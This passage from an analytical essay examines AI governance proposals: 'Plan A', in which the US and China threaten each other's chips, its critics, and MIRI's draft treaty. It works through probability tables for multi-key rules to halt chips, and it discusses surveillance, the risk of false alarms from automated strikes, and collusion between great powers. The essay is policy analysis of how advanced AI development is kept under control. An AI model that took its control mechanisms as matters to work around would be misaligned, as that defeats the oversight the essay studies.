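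For example, suppose that losing its chips would do China 30 units of harm, and that the American project has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that would do China 100 units of harm. If destroying the American chips halved the risk, it would prevent 20 units of expected harm. That is less than the 30 China would suffer from losing its own chips, so China would do better to let the United States continue. If China thought the risk was 80%, the same action would prevent 40 units and be worthwhile. The threat therefore works only if governments remain convinced that the danger is very great. Losing the chips would also do more harm each year as the economy came to depend more on AI. Forethought adds that both countries would have to destroy each other's chip factories and AI-run industry too, or they could quickly replace the lost chips.

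When the interviewer raised a similar objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, Kokotajlo agreed that other countries might let the United States go ahead if they thought its system was probably safe. He considered this better than the current race, because the world would have had several more years to study AI. But his answer depends on governments judging the risk correctly, and he says the plan is most likely to fail because regulators approve dangerous AI by mistake.

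Plan A lets the United States and China each threaten the other, but such threats are harder to organize among more countries. Suppose Europe caught up and built some data centers where the United States could destroy them and others where only China could. The United States could not then destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help, and China might instead join Europe in breaking the deal.

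Forethought suggests that governments could eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers after a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the US and Chinese economies. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would mean almost a 10% chance of at least one over ten years. Automating the decision would also remove the people who might refuse to carry out a mistaken order.

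Forethought proposes freezing the number of chips while allowing slow progress in software. Countries would then have fewer chips to race with if the deal failed, and could still add more later. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers Plan A because nobody can make the world forget an algorithm. More chips would also let companies use safer methods even if these needed ten times as much computing, though neither side is sure that it is right.

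Plan A estimates a roughly 50% chance that the deal would end or seriously weaken before 2040, which is the outcome at issue in the dispute over dry tinder.

### The same monitoring without the safeguards

Plan A would ban new open-weight models after 2030. Developers publish the weights of such models, so other people can run and modify them on their own computers. Plan A warns that terrorists could remove a model's safety training and use it to design a pandemic.

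Alexander accepts that the ban would be a real loss of freedom, though companies might stop giving such models away anyway once training costs billions of dollars. Plan A would instead make companies publish their methods, so that any company with enough compute could build a similar model. This could protect a country from depending on one supplier, but it would do much less for individuals or small firms that wanted to keep their work private, because they could not train a frontier model themselves.

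The plan's limits on surveillance also look weak. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes devices that would let governments read what passes through the computers that run AI systems. The plan calls for "zero data retention," meaning companies do not store what users write, but full protection would cover at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. A weaker version would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. At those limits, only about one-millionth of the total computing power would be fully protected. If people used AI for most of their work, a government that could read what passes through the rest would see an enormous amount of that work.

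Critics ask why governments would keep the safeguards once they had the monitoring. Each government has strong reasons to stop the other from violating the deal, but little reason to protect the other's citizens from surveillance. Both could drop the privacy rules and still enforce the deal against each other. Alexander shares part of this worry, since a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the duty to publish research.

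One author answered that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much stronger privacy rules. He argued that every other plan except a complete shutdown of AI development carries the same danger, and that several governments sharing power would be much better than one dictator. This is a fair defense of Plan A when the alternative is an unrestricted race, in which companies and governments might gain the same powers with less public scrutiny.

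Plan A's safeguards might not survive. The plan would build much of the equipment that an abusive government needs, and its protection against abuse would depend on rules that the same government could change. A stronger design would have each country verify the other's safeguards, for example by letting foreign auditors confirm that the devices do not store private messages. But governments would have to want this protection for their citizens enough to bargain for it.

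### MIRI's treaty and its council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published in 2025, would have a coalition led by the United States and China halt the development of more dangerous AI. Plan A would let AI systems become about as capable as the best human experts by the mid-2030s, then pause development at that level.

Kokotajlo says people at MIRI expect that, before AI reaches expert level, those in charge will approve systems that seem trustworthy but are not. A halt would require fewer decisions about which systems to trust. People can more easily agree on whether a company has trained a model above a fixed size than on whether a new method of learning is safe. But Kokotajlo fears that a new president might abandon a shutdown before anyone had solved the safety problem. A secret project would also gain more from a given number of chips if everyone else had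 stopped.

The draft treaty includes a permanent technical body and an executive council, so it relies less on improvised bargaining than Plan A does. Governments could use the council to examine evidence and settle a dispute before anyone stops a chip. The technical body could also limit the connections between chips, which is much milder than destroying a data center.

A council does not remove the conflict between its strongest members. If the United States and China could each veto its decisions, it could not act against either of them, just as the Security Council could not act against Russia. Without a veto, each would have to accept being outvoted on a matter of national security. The United States objected to the satellite agency in 1979 partly for this reason. Critics of Plan A suspect that any procedure acceptable to the United States would be unacceptable to China, and MIRI's council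 faces the same difficulty.

### How many keys should it take to stop the chips?

Suppose each of the five states holds a key, and they agree on a rule for stopping the chips in any one state. Each state has a 5% chance of misusing its key in a given year and a 70% chance of using it in a real emergency. Assume for now that the states decide independently.

If each state acts with probability p, the chance that at least three of the five act is

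10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵.

With p = 0.05, the chance that three or more misuse their keys is about 0.1%. With p = 0.7, the chance that at least three respond to an emergency is about 84%, so they fail to stop it about 16% of the time. The table compares this rule with others.

| Keys needed to stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful halt in a year | Chance of failing to stop a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
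| One | 23% | 0.2% |
| Two | 2% | 3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 16% |
| Five | Under 0.0001% | 83% |

The best rule depends on how often emergencies happen and how bad they are. If there is a 1% chance of one each year, requiring two keys is better than requiring three when an unstopped emergency is more than about 16 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Letting any one state stop the chips is better still only when an unstopped emergency is more than about 720 times as bad. Someone who fears human extinction might accept even the one-state rule, while someone who expects serious but recoverable accidents would probably want three keys.

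Plan A gives the United States and China each the key to the other's chips. With the same probabilities, there would be a 10% chance each year that at least one of them misused its key. If one country caused an emergency, only the other could stop it, and would fail to do so 30% of the time. On these numbers, both risks are higher under Plan A than under a two-key rule among five states. The threat of retaliation would probably reduce misuse, but it would also make a government more hesitant to act in a real emergency.

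Engineers could build a three-key rule from the same kind of codes. Each state would regularly send its own code, and the chips would run as long as at least three codes arrived, so three states could stop the chips by withholding their codes. The system would need a way to distinguish a deliberate halt from a broken network connection.

All the calculations for five states are wrong if key-holders act together. Suppose B and C depend on A for chips and military protection, and always do what A asks. Under the three-key rule, A can then stop anyone's chips, so the chance of a wrongful halt rises from 0.1% to 5%. D and E cannot stop an emergency without A's group, so the chance of failure rises from 16% to 30%. If A causes the emergency, B and C will side with it, and D and E will have only two of the three keys needed to stop it.

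Collusion between the two strongest states would be even harder to resist. Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred tabletop exercises in which people play governments and AI companies. In one, the American president became a dictator and agreed with China's leader to divide the world. Europe and others tried to stop this, apparently without much success. We can't judge from an exercise like this how likely such a bargain is, but it shows that rivals who can check each other may prefer to share control.

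Giving keys to more states helps only if some of them can safely refuse both great powers. If D and E are the only such states, a two-key rule would let them stop A only if both acted, which would happen 49% of the time. The same rule would let A and B stop the chips in D or E whenever A wished.
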